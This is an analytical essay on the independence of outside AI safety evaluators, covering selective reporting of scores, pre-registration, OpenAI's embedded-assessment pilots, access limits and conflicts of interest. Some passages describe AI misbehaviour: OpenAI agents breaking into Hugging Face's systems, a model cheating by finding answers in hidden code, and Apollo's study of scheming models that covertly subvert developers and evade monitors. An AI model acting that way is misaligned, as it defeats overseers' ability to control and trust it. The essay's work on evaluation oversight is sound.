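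With other kinds of noise, selection makes things worse even for a fully informed reader. For example, poor elicitation can occasionally produce a score far below the truth. If every error lowers the score and the errors are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.5, the reader flags 26% of safe models when given a single result and 43% when given the lowest of five. In this case, a developer that picks the lowest score is mostly picking the evaluator that was worst at eliciting the model's abilities.

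Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact rule for a single published result. Let F(x) be the probability that one evaluation errs in the developer's favour by less than x. Selection helps the reader if the logarithm of −log F is concave, as with normal errors, and hurts the reader if it is convex, as with the exponential errors above. If it is linear, F is a Gumbel distribution and selection makes no difference.

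Even with normal errors, readers would do far better with all five results. By averaging them, readers could still clear no more than 10% of dangerous models while flagging fewer than 0.1% of safe ones.

Readers of AI evaluations usually don't know how many results there were. In the normal example, a reader who thinks the lowest of five results is the only one, and keeps the cutoff at 0.36, will clear 41% of dangerous models instead of 10%. In an earlier version of the paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) found that uncertainty about the number of results tends to hurt readers. They also found that selection can help an unsuspecting reader who is strongly inclined to reject, because the extra good cases accepted can outweigh the extra bad ones. It would be unwise to assume that readers of system cards are so sceptical.

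The 2021 paper shows that, with normally distributed errors, publishing only the best of a known number of results helps readers, but publishing only the results that meet a fixed standard harms them. If every published score is under the safety limit, scores from dangerous models look much more like scores from safe ones.

Withholding results can backfire when readers know how many evaluations took place. If they know that five evaluators tested a model but see only one result, they may assume that the other four were terrible. The developer could then gain by publishing the second-best result to show that it wasn't so bad, and the same reasoning would apply to the third, fourth and fifth. Economists call this unravelling. Di Tillio and colleagues show that it leads to full disclosure in a version of their model where the party holding the data can't commit to withholding some of it. But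 an AI developer can avoid unravelling if the public never learns that the other evaluations took place.

### A simulation of an evaluator that sells extra tries

Dave and colleagues simulated how letting developers pay for the chance to choose among their results might affect a whole market. The simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of customers, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. In the version they call "evaluator capture", the evaluator becomes a company that charges for each submission. A developer can submit up to ten times per round and keep its best score. Developers that pay also get early information about what new benchmarks reward, and some have extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions.

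In two runs, language models made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator. Compared with matching runs without these changes, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened by 0.011 in one run and 0.008 in the other, an average of 0.010. This is small compared with typical scores in the simulation, which are around 0.7. Some widening is expected, because taking the best of several noisy scores inflates them by design.

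The effect on market concentration was inconsistent. Dave and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the developers' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly. In 30 runs where the actors followed fixed rules, concentration rose by 0.041 on average, but a change at least that large would happen about 20% of the time if there were no real effect. In the two runs with language models, it fell by 0.029 on average.

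One developer gained about eight percentage points of market share in the language-model runs while spending a slightly smaller part of its budget on safety. Dave and colleagues attribute the gain to the developer's ability to use the extra submissions. If real markets worked this way, selling extra submissions would reward developers more for testing repeatedly than for investing in safety.

The simulation can't show that they do, because its model defines what satisfies customers. Dave and colleagues also removed the usual delay in reporting scores and made early access valuable enough for its effect to stand out from random variation. They describe the simulation as "a hypothesis generator rather than a predictor" and note that two runs can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size.

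Their main experiment, which doesn't involve conflicts of interest, tested the effect of keeping test questions secret, a popular defence against gaming. Making every benchmark private narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three. For instance, the hidden version of a medical benchmark gave more credit for general reasoning and less for knowledge. The developers' models were better at reasoning, so their scores rose even though they were no more useful to customers who needed medical knowledge. Evaluators that hide their tests therefore still need to check that the tests measure the right thing.

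### Registering evaluations in advance

With a public register of evaluations, readers would know how many results to expect. Before testing began, the developer and evaluator would record who would test which version of the model, what question they would investigate, how they would score the tasks and when they would stop. The evaluator would then have to publish the result whatever it was, even if the developer ended the work early. Medical researchers already register drug trials, partly because sponsors were more likely to publish trials with favourable results.

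In the opening example, readers would see five entries in the register and then five results. The model would wrongly pass about 1% of the time if judged on the average of the five, compared with 58% if the developer could choose one result to publish.

A duty to publish is hard to enforce without a register, because outsiders don't know about evaluations that are never published. A register alone would show that results were missing, and suspicious readers might put some pressure on the developer to release them, but less careful readers would still see only the good results.

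Singh and colleagues proposed similar rules for Chatbot Arena. The site would permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit, such as three, on how many private versions a developer can test at once. The limit would reduce the advantage of picking the best score even if some scores stayed private, since the best of three results is on average only 0.85σ above the true score. But a developer could test three more versions the following month, so the limit can't replace full publication.

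Registration deals with some kinds of selection better than others. A recorded stopping rule makes it obvious if an evaluator stopped early. The evaluator can also record a digital fingerprint of the model's files to prevent a switch of versions, since anyone with access to the released model's files can later check that they match. If the developer narrows the question, readers can see what it left out, but they won't have the missing results. Registration can't stop a developer from hiring the evaluator with the mildest method, which would require someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator.

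Developers could also run similar tests in-house and register an evaluation only when they expect to pass. This is less harmful than it sounds, because good luck on an in-house test doesn't carry over to a new one, so the practice favours models that really do well on that kind of test. It becomes a problem if the test has a known weakness that the developer can exploit, which is a good reason for evaluators to keep some tasks private.

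Some information would have to stay secret. An evaluator can't publish a list of tasks about making pathogens, but it could file the list with a government agency and publish a cryptographic hash of it to prove later that the list hadn't changed. Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep unreleased models confidential. The register could withhold entries about such models until release, with a deadline so that a developer couldn't hide a bad result by cancelling or renaming the model.

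The strongest objection to registration is that it could reduce testing. Di Tillio and colleagues show that someone who could forbid selection might prefer to allow it, because the hope of finding a favourable result encourages researchers to gather more evidence. Similarly, a developer that had to publish every embarrassing result might stop inviting outsiders to test early versions, when there is still plenty of time to fix faults. To avoid this, the rules could cover only evaluations that a developer will cite to support releasing a model. The developer would have to name those evaluations before seeing the results, because otherwise it could cite only the ones it liked.

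## Access and contract terms as a source of pressure

An evaluator that refuses all payment from a developer still depends on it for access to unreleased models. To find out whether something went wrong in training, the evaluator also needs the developer's records, because outsiders can't repeat a frontier training run. Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised OpenAI's system for outside testing, says that OpenAI sometimes asks specialists to review the design of such large experiments instead of reproducing them. The evaluator also needs to talk to staff, who know which logs exist and which tests failed. It will need the same access, records and conversations to evaluate the next model.

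A developer can use anything an evaluator needs from it to reward or punish the evaluator without ending the relationship. For example, it can answer requests slowly, or send a summary when the evaluator wanted the raw data. The evaluator often can't tell whether a delay is a punishment or the result of an engineer having too much work, so it may become careful not to displease the developer, even if the developer never meant to pressure it.

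Short contracts also put pressure on evaluators. An evaluator whose access comes up for renewal every year writes every report while hoping for renewal. Under a three-year agreement that the developer couldn't end because of a finding, only the reports near the end would be written under that pressure. Short pilots create the most pressure, but they are a sensible way to start when neither side knows what problems will come up.

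### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside organisations, would assess the company's models from the inside. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

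The table compares the four agreements, using OpenAI's descriptions and the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. "Alignment" here means whether a model does what its developers intend, and "reinforcement learning" is training that rewards a model for successful outputs.

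| Assessor | Question | Access | Payment | Publication | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | OpenAI supplies computing; any fee is unclear | Two public reports, with redactions that Apollo can describe | Agreed claims, models and periods |
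| Goodfire | What do models' internal workings reveal during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Findings as the work progresses | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | METR takes no money from AI companies | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | One training run |
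| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | None; OpenAI covers computing | Transluce controls the text, subject to redactions | Six weeks; no results on internal-only models |

Little of the pressure on METR or Transluce comes from payment. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that the nonprofit has carried out no paid evaluations so far. But while Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This will show readers some of the pressure, and may make OpenAI more reluctant to refuse without a good reason.

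### Scope and time

METR will be able to set its own priorities, search the records and try to provoke misbehaviour from checkpoints within the training run it examines. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour and, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter thezvi, had asked to analyse incidents inside the company.

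Suppose serious misbehaviour occurred in three of a developer's 20 training runs. An evaluator that examines one run at random has a 15% chance of picking one of the three, and an evaluator that examines five at random has about a 60% chance of picking at least one. If the developer picks the run, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 100%, and outsiders can't calculate it. OpenAI's largest run is a reasonable place to start, because new kinds of misbehaviour are probably most important there, but evaluators would still learn little about the other runs from a clean result.

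OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outside testers. A scope agreed in advance isn't well suited to this, since a developer can't list problems it doesn't know about. A better contract might fix the scope for most of the evaluator's time and let the evaluator spend the rest on whatever it finds suspicious.

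Apollo's assessment has the opposite difficulty, because its questions are very broad compared with its access. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks before the pilot, sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. The claims are that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about it. Apollo argues that evaluators would need deep and persistent access to check these claims.

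The claim that a model never tried something is especially hard to check. Suppose an evaluator reads 10,000 randomly chosen records of a model's internal use and finds no attempted subversion. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 uses. If the company ran the model a million times, there could still have been up to about 300 attempts. If the company chose the 10,000 records, the evaluator can't draw even this conclusion about the rest.

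UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. This last condition is useful but hard for Apollo to verify, because checking the reason for withholding a document may require reading it.

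Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo might be able to assess only part of the first of its four claims. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive answer.

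EconoTimes is a small outlet, and OpenAI may understand the agreement differently. But if the report is accurate, Apollo's public criticism of OpenAI during the pilot is also evidence of its independence, because an evaluator that cared most about keeping its access would probably not have spoken out.

Transluce will face a different kind of pressure. Its six-week assessment begins in early December, and it and OpenAI intend to follow this with a longer one in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be writing its first report at about the same time as it negotiates the terms of its second assessment. OpenAI could remove this pressure by committing to the second assessment before it sees the first report.

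### Choosing the people

Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work at its offices, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI has a similar power over many of the other assessors' staff. Some screening is necessary. METR has studied the internal models of four competing developers, and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that AI companies worry about embedded evaluators taking secrets to rivals.

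A developer could use the same power to exclude a researcher with a record of harsh findings, citing security as the reason. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this. Outsiders would be more likely to notice such an exclusion if OpenAI had to give the evaluator a written reason for each rejection and the evaluator could publish the number of rejections.

OpenAI also decides in advance which of its employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo may suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees therefore can't report problems confidentially through Apollo. This matters because employees are the people most likely to tell an evaluator about tests whose results it wouldn't otherwise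 know to request.

What employees say in approved conversations is also difficult to publish, because Apollo can use it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it lets OpenAI choose which statements to confirm.

Suppose employees make 100 statements to an evaluator, half favourable to the developer and half unfavourable. The developer declines to confirm 10% of the favourable ones, for confidentiality reasons, and 80% of the unfavourable ones. The evaluator can then publish 45 favourable statements and 10 unfavourable ones, so about 82% of the published statements will be favourable. The developer has declined to confirm 45 statements, 40 of which are unfavourable.

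Apollo's agreement partly protects readers against this, because Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In the example, a reader who learned that the developer had declined 45 statements would have good reason to be suspicious. The evaluator might also confirm some of the missing statements from documents, if it had enough access.

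### Reviewing, redacting and delaying the report

Developers' rights over a finished report range from checking it for secrets to approving its publication. METR disclosed that its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol required review and approval by OpenAI's communications and legal teams. SecureBio's terms give developers less power than this. METR's report included unwelcome findings, such as the model's frequent cheating, so OpenAI evidently approved at least some of them. Readers can't tell whether the approved text was milder than METR's first draft, or whether METR softened that draft because it knew OpenAI would review it.

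METR and Redwood Research accepted tighter limits when they examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to CNA, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a finding was missing because the evaluators never made it or because OpenAI removed it.

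The terms for Apollo and Transluce are better on this point. OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce can likewise say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. These rights stop a heavily redacted report from looking complete, although readers still can't see the missing evidence.

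Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will examine at least one. This could be a serious gap, because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, if it releases it at all. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on an internal one, the public would learn only about the released models. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can put pressure on OpenAI's managers, but outsiders must trust it to do so.

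Developers may also want time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include time for repairs. Publishing an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker, so a delay is often right. But without a deadline, a developer could postpone an embarrassing report for as long as it claimed to be working on a fix. Security researchers commonly give companies a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publish.

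A delay is also more useful if the evaluator can test the fixes. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified this when they published their summary. A right to retest would have let them tell readers whether the vulnerabilities were gone.

If the parties disagree, Transluce can go to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce's list of the main terms doesn't cover what would happen if OpenAI ended the pilot early. A developer that could both end an evaluation and prevent the evaluator from publishing partial results would have great power in any dispute. A clause that let the evaluator publish its findings up to the termination date would remove much of this power.

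Evaluators also have some bargaining power. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI developers and the US government, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a respected evaluator withdrew and explained why, OpenAI would find it harder to claim to be meeting those commitments. This threat is most useful to an evaluator with other work and secure funding, and it is much weaker if the contract forbids the evaluator to explain why it left.

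### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Demand for broader access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated the incident at OpenAI. METR's staff had no fee to lose, but the terms of access still limited what the team could do.

According to Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave the team only two days on site. It later invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days. The three researchers therefore had at most 18 person-days at OpenAI's offices. Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 person-days if they work full time for four months.

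The team had so much material that it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. It warned in its report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or missing important details. An investigation like this can miss a great deal even if nobody wants to please the company. The repeated invitations created a further risk, because the researchers needed OpenAI's goodwill to return while they were still investigating the company. Agreeing on the number of days in advance, with a right to extra time if there was more material than expected, would have avoided this risk.

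### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An employee investigating a failed test can often look up the code, search old messages and ask the person who ran it. An evaluator with the same access could follow a lead without first explaining to the developer what it suspected.

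In October, METR similarly said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying comparable questions, according to Mother Jones.

Critics say OpenAI's November agreements fall well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seem really able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce agrees with the criticism of access and says its own is "not comparable" to an employee's.

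OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a process for obtaining company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

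OpenAI's pilots offer raw reasoning, training records and intermediate checkpoints, which is far more than most outsiders have ever seen, and an evaluator could learn a lot from them. But Altman promised access like an employee's, which includes the freedom to look at things that nobody selected. The lack of an industry standard may explain why OpenAI started with pilots, but it doesn't explain why they exclude Slack or require advance approval for conversations. OpenAI would need to justify those limits on other grounds, such as privacy or the protection of secrets.

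### The October dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the company's technical point of contact for two of the outside evaluators. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration.

The researchers say they fear that OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

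These accounts don't settle whether the dismissals were justified. A company must be able to act against an employee who reveals secrets without permission, and helping an evaluator doesn't entitle an employee to share everything. The researchers also have a grievance against their former employer, although Balesni's account of the negotiations fits the limits that Transluce and Apollo later described.

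The dismissals could make evaluations less informative even if OpenAI was right. Suppose an employee could tell an evaluator about a worrying test but isn't sure whether the contract allows it. If the employee thinks there is a 5% chance of losing a job worth $1 million over the next few years, speaking up has an expected cost of $50,000, and many people would say nothing. Written rules about what staff may share, and a promise not to punish honest mistakes, would reduce this cost without letting employees reveal whatever they liked.

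### What Anthropic has done since its pledge

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised employee-like access in September. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture comes closer to that, but Accenture is paid and so lacks financial independence. OpenAI's agreements with METR and Transluce provide narrower access and involve no fee.

METR's October assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is a better test of whether Anthropic will tolerate inconvenient findings. Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR published a higher estimate than the company's own. Boise State Public Radio reports that the findings raised concerns about how close developers are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. Anthropic therefore didn't use its control over the evidence to keep METR's conclusion from attracting attention. Whether it gives METR or a similar nonprofit the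 same freedom as Accenture would be a better indication of how seriously it takes the pledge.

### Double-blind evaluation

Some of the terms above exist because each side has secrets. A developer doesn't want anyone to copy its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and an evaluator doesn't want the developer to train on its test questions. In a double-blind evaluation, neither side sees the other's secrets. In medicine, the term instead describes trials in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug.

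A secure enclave, hardware that keeps data hidden even from the owner of the computer, can let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. The developer and the evaluator first inspect and approve the program that will run the test. The hardware then produces a signed proof that it is running exactly that program. Once both sides have checked the proof, the developer sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. The program decrypts them inside the enclave, puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and releases only the results both sides agreed to.

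This improves on testing through the developer's own computers, where the developer could read the questions in its logs. It also removes some reasons for denying evaluators access, since a developer can't credibly claim that the test would expose its weights. If the program publishes the score automatically, the developer can't ask for changes before release.

The developer still decides whether and when to take part, and with which version of the model. A fingerprint of the weights can guard against a later switch of versions, but it can't stop the developer from refusing to run the test. An evaluator that wants to test the next model therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

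Secrecy also makes some evaluations worse. An evaluator that sees only a score won't notice that the model found the answers in hidden code, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and can't adjust its prompts when the model misunderstands a task. Showing the evaluator the model's answers to the evaluator's questions would help with both problems, but it would also reveal more about how the model behaves. Such tests can't replace interviews with staff or the records of a training run, so the method is most useful for measuring a capability with a fixed set of questions.

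### Protection for researchers who work uninvited

Researchers can study released models without an invitation, but they usually need an account, which the developer can close if they break its terms of use. A serious test of safeguards may involve prompts that those terms forbid. In the United States, researchers may also worry about laws against unauthorised access to computers and against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material. Even if a developer never sues anyone, it can discourage research if a university's lawyers think it might sue.

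A safe harbour would reduce this risk. The developer would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing its products in good faith, as long as they protected users' data, avoided causing harm and reported dangerous flaws privately before publishing. A promise not to sue isn't enough by itself, because automated systems might still suspend researchers who ask dangerous questions.

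If the developer decides who counts as a good-faith researcher, it can still favour people who criticise it gently. An outside body, such as a university consortium, could make that decision and hear appeals from researchers who lose their accounts. The law could also protect researchers, so that they wouldn't depend on a company's promise. Developers would reasonably want limits on these protections, since a criminal who was caught could otherwise claim to have been doing research.

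Safe harbours would let more people publish findings about a model without the developer's consent, but only findings they could make using the released product. Transluce says embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight, and it plans to continue its public research and support wider access for other researchers. An evaluator that can do useful work from the outside also has less to lose when a developer threatens to withdraw the evaluator's access.

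## Donors, jobs, shareholdings and the rules on disclosing them

An evaluator that takes no fee from a developer and doesn't depend on it for access may still have a donor who owns shares in the company or a researcher who hopes to work there. These ties are harder for outsiders to spot than a contract because they involve individuals and can go back years.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the ties among AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, SecureBio and Transluce. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money and has given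 heavily to AI safety. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organisations he discusses, has worked for OpenAI and for a charity that advises donors. A METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce.

A map like this shows where to look for bias, but the ties on it vary widely in strength and can even create opposing biases.

### Donors who own shares

A donor with shares in a developer loses money if a harsh report lowers the company's value. For example, a foundation with $2 billion might hold 40% of it in one developer's shares. A report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the foundation $40 million, eight times as much as a $5 million grant to the evaluator that wrote it. Few evaluations would move a share price that much, and a donor who funds AI safety work may be glad that someone found the problem. But the evaluator has to guess how the donor will react, as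 it does with a client.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders of the evaluators to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. The transfer removes the donor's chance to get richer from a clean report, but the charity still has more to give away if the shares rise, and the evaluator may hope to receive some of that money.

Funders' own rules deal with only part of this problem. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list or to trade on confidential information, though it exempts index funds. These rules can stop an employee from profiting from a grant decision, but they don't apply to the investments of the organisation's donors.

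Having many donors helps protect an evaluator's independence, but only if the donors have different interests. An evaluator with ten donors who give equal amounts could lose any one and keep 90% of its income. If eight of the ten held shares in the same developer, a report that hurt the company could put 80% of that income at risk. Koivula and Tlaie add that philanthropic support for assessors is unpredictable, which gives an evaluator more reason to worry about offending any donor.

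### Shares, jobs and friends

Evaluators' staff may own shares in a developer themselves, particularly if they used to work there. They may also hope to work there in future, and the hope can be worth far more than the shares. Suppose a researcher owns $100,000 of a developer's shares and a harsh report would lower their value by 2%. The researcher would lose $2,000. If a job at the developer would pay $600,000 a year more for three years, and a favourable report would raise the chance of getting it by ten percentage points, the report would be worth $180,000 to the same researcher. (These figures are invented, but the pay gap between nonprofits and frontier developers can be very large.)

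A developer may also prefer to hire people who find problems that others missed. If so, the prospect of a job would encourage careful work, though probably more on technical faults than on public criticism of the company's managers.

Owning shares in an evaluator can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, and Goodfire's shareholders would have much more to gain from such a sale than from any fee for assessing OpenAI's models.

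Former employees of a developer no longer depend on it for a salary, but they may still have shares, friends there, or a grudge. They are also some of the most useful evaluators, because they know which records exist and how the company makes decisions. Banning them from evaluations would remove these conflicts of interest but also much of the expertise.

Friendships are harder to regulate than financial ties. AI safety is a small field, and many evaluators have studied, worked or lived with people at the companies they assess. Evaluators who work inside a developer for months will make new friends there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators to reduce bias from familiarity and the risk of capture over repeated engagements. Each new team would have to learn the developer's systems, so rotation makes more sense after a year than after six weeks.

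### Bias that evaluators don't notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals tend to be unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. In their "moral seduction theory", pressure builds up gradually, and each small concession seems reasonable to the person making it. On this account, bias often doesn't come from the deliberate choice in the examples so far, in which the evaluator knows what a favourable report is worth and decides whether to shade the findings.

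Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared participants' public judgements with their private ones. Being affiliated with someone who wanted a particular answer influenced both, even when participants had a clear incentive to be objective. The public and private judgements were consistent, so the researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

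Bias can arise when people check unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. For example, an evaluator might mark a model's answers to 100 hazardous tasks, of which the model has really solved 60. In the first round, the evaluator mismarks 10% of the successes and 10% of the failures, so it records six successes as failures and four failures as successes, giving a score of 58. The evaluator finds this worryingly high and rechecks only the answers marked as successes. It correctly changes four of them to failures, which brings the score down to 54, six points below the true score. If it had also rechecked the answers marked as failures, it would have reached the correct score of 60.

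Fear of exposure does little to prevent errors that evaluators don't know they are making. An evaluator that doesn't think it has anything to hide won't weigh the chance of exposure against what it would gain. Honest staff's discomfort with lying won't help either, because they don't think they are lying. Better protection comes from procedures that work whatever the evaluator believes, such as rechecking a random sample of all answers or having people mark transcripts without knowing which company made the model.

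The experiments tested individual judgements, often about ambiguous questions. A task that a computer marks leaves less room for bias than an interview or a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Embedded assessments depend heavily on such interviews and judgements, so unconscious bias is probably a greater danger in them than in an ordinary benchmark.

### What AEF-1 requires

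The main attempt to set rules for these ties is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, the Forum's voluntary standard, which evaluators wrote for themselves. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR. SecureBio helped to develop the standard, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions contributions from METR staff. These evaluators therefore knew what they needed from developers, but they also had an interest in rules that their own organisations could meet.

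An evaluator can publish a completed AEF-1 checklist with its report. The table lists the main conditions, drawn from SecureBio's account of how it meets them and the clauses Bak-Coleman quotes.

| Subject | What the evaluator does | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Requests versions close to the released model, and others without safety filters; states publicly if access was insufficient | The developer can refuse |
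| Contingent payment | Accepts no funding that depends on the results | The evaluator may hope for repeat work |
| Control | Allows the developer no organisational or financial control over it | The clause covers only the developer under assessment |
| Disclosure | Reports who paid, and any other relevant conflict of interest | Readers must judge how much the conflict matters |
| Analysis | Chooses the methods and controls the interpretation and the text | Staff may be biased without knowing it |
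| Publication | Describes methods, results and access; removes confidential or hazardous details and indicates whether this affects the conclusions | Readers can't see what is missing |

The condition on contingent payment is the clearest of these. A bonus for a clean report would break it, and an auditor could find the bonus in the contract. A promise of future work in return for a clean report would compromise independence just as much, but the parties would be unlikely to write it down.

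The clause on disclosure is much broader, requiring that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". An evaluator can comply by telling readers about a conflict, without making the person concerned step aside. Such recusal is common in other fields. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, for instance, let an expert with a relevant tie discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

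METR commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Under the policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, staff should write down every potential conflict in full, along with what each person contributed, and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this account would trust the assessment materially less. This test covers friendships and job offers as well as shares. But METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think, and research on unconscious bias suggests they will tend to guess in their own favour.

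### The gaps Bak-Coleman found

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum referred him to AEF-1. He mentions no other reply, and this one didn't satisfy him. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), published on 3 December, he argues that the standard has large loopholes and gives examples of evaluators he thinks have used them.

The checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". It doesn't cover people who have just left a developer, have recently finished consulting for one, or have a job offer from one. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well as current ones. *PNAS*, a general science journal, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

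Bak-Coleman's most serious example comes from METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. He says one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was "No". That answer seems to have been correct, because someone discussing a job doesn't yet have it. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures in the assessment, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though the employment question didn't require it.

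This supports his criticism of the question more than it supports any suggestion that METR hid the conflict. It leaves open whether disclosure was enough. A researcher discussing a job with Anthropic has a strong personal reason not to offend the company, and METR could have kept that person away from the most subjective parts of the work. How much that would have mattered depends on what the researcher did and when the talks began.

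Another example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI and joined METR. METR credited him under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI and three other companies. Bak-Coleman found no mention of his recent employment at OpenAI in the report's AEF-1 checklist. A 48-month disclosure rule like that of *PNAS* would have required METR to include it. As one contributor, Cunningham may have had little effect on the report's conclusions about OpenAI, but adding a line to the checklist would have taken METR little effort.

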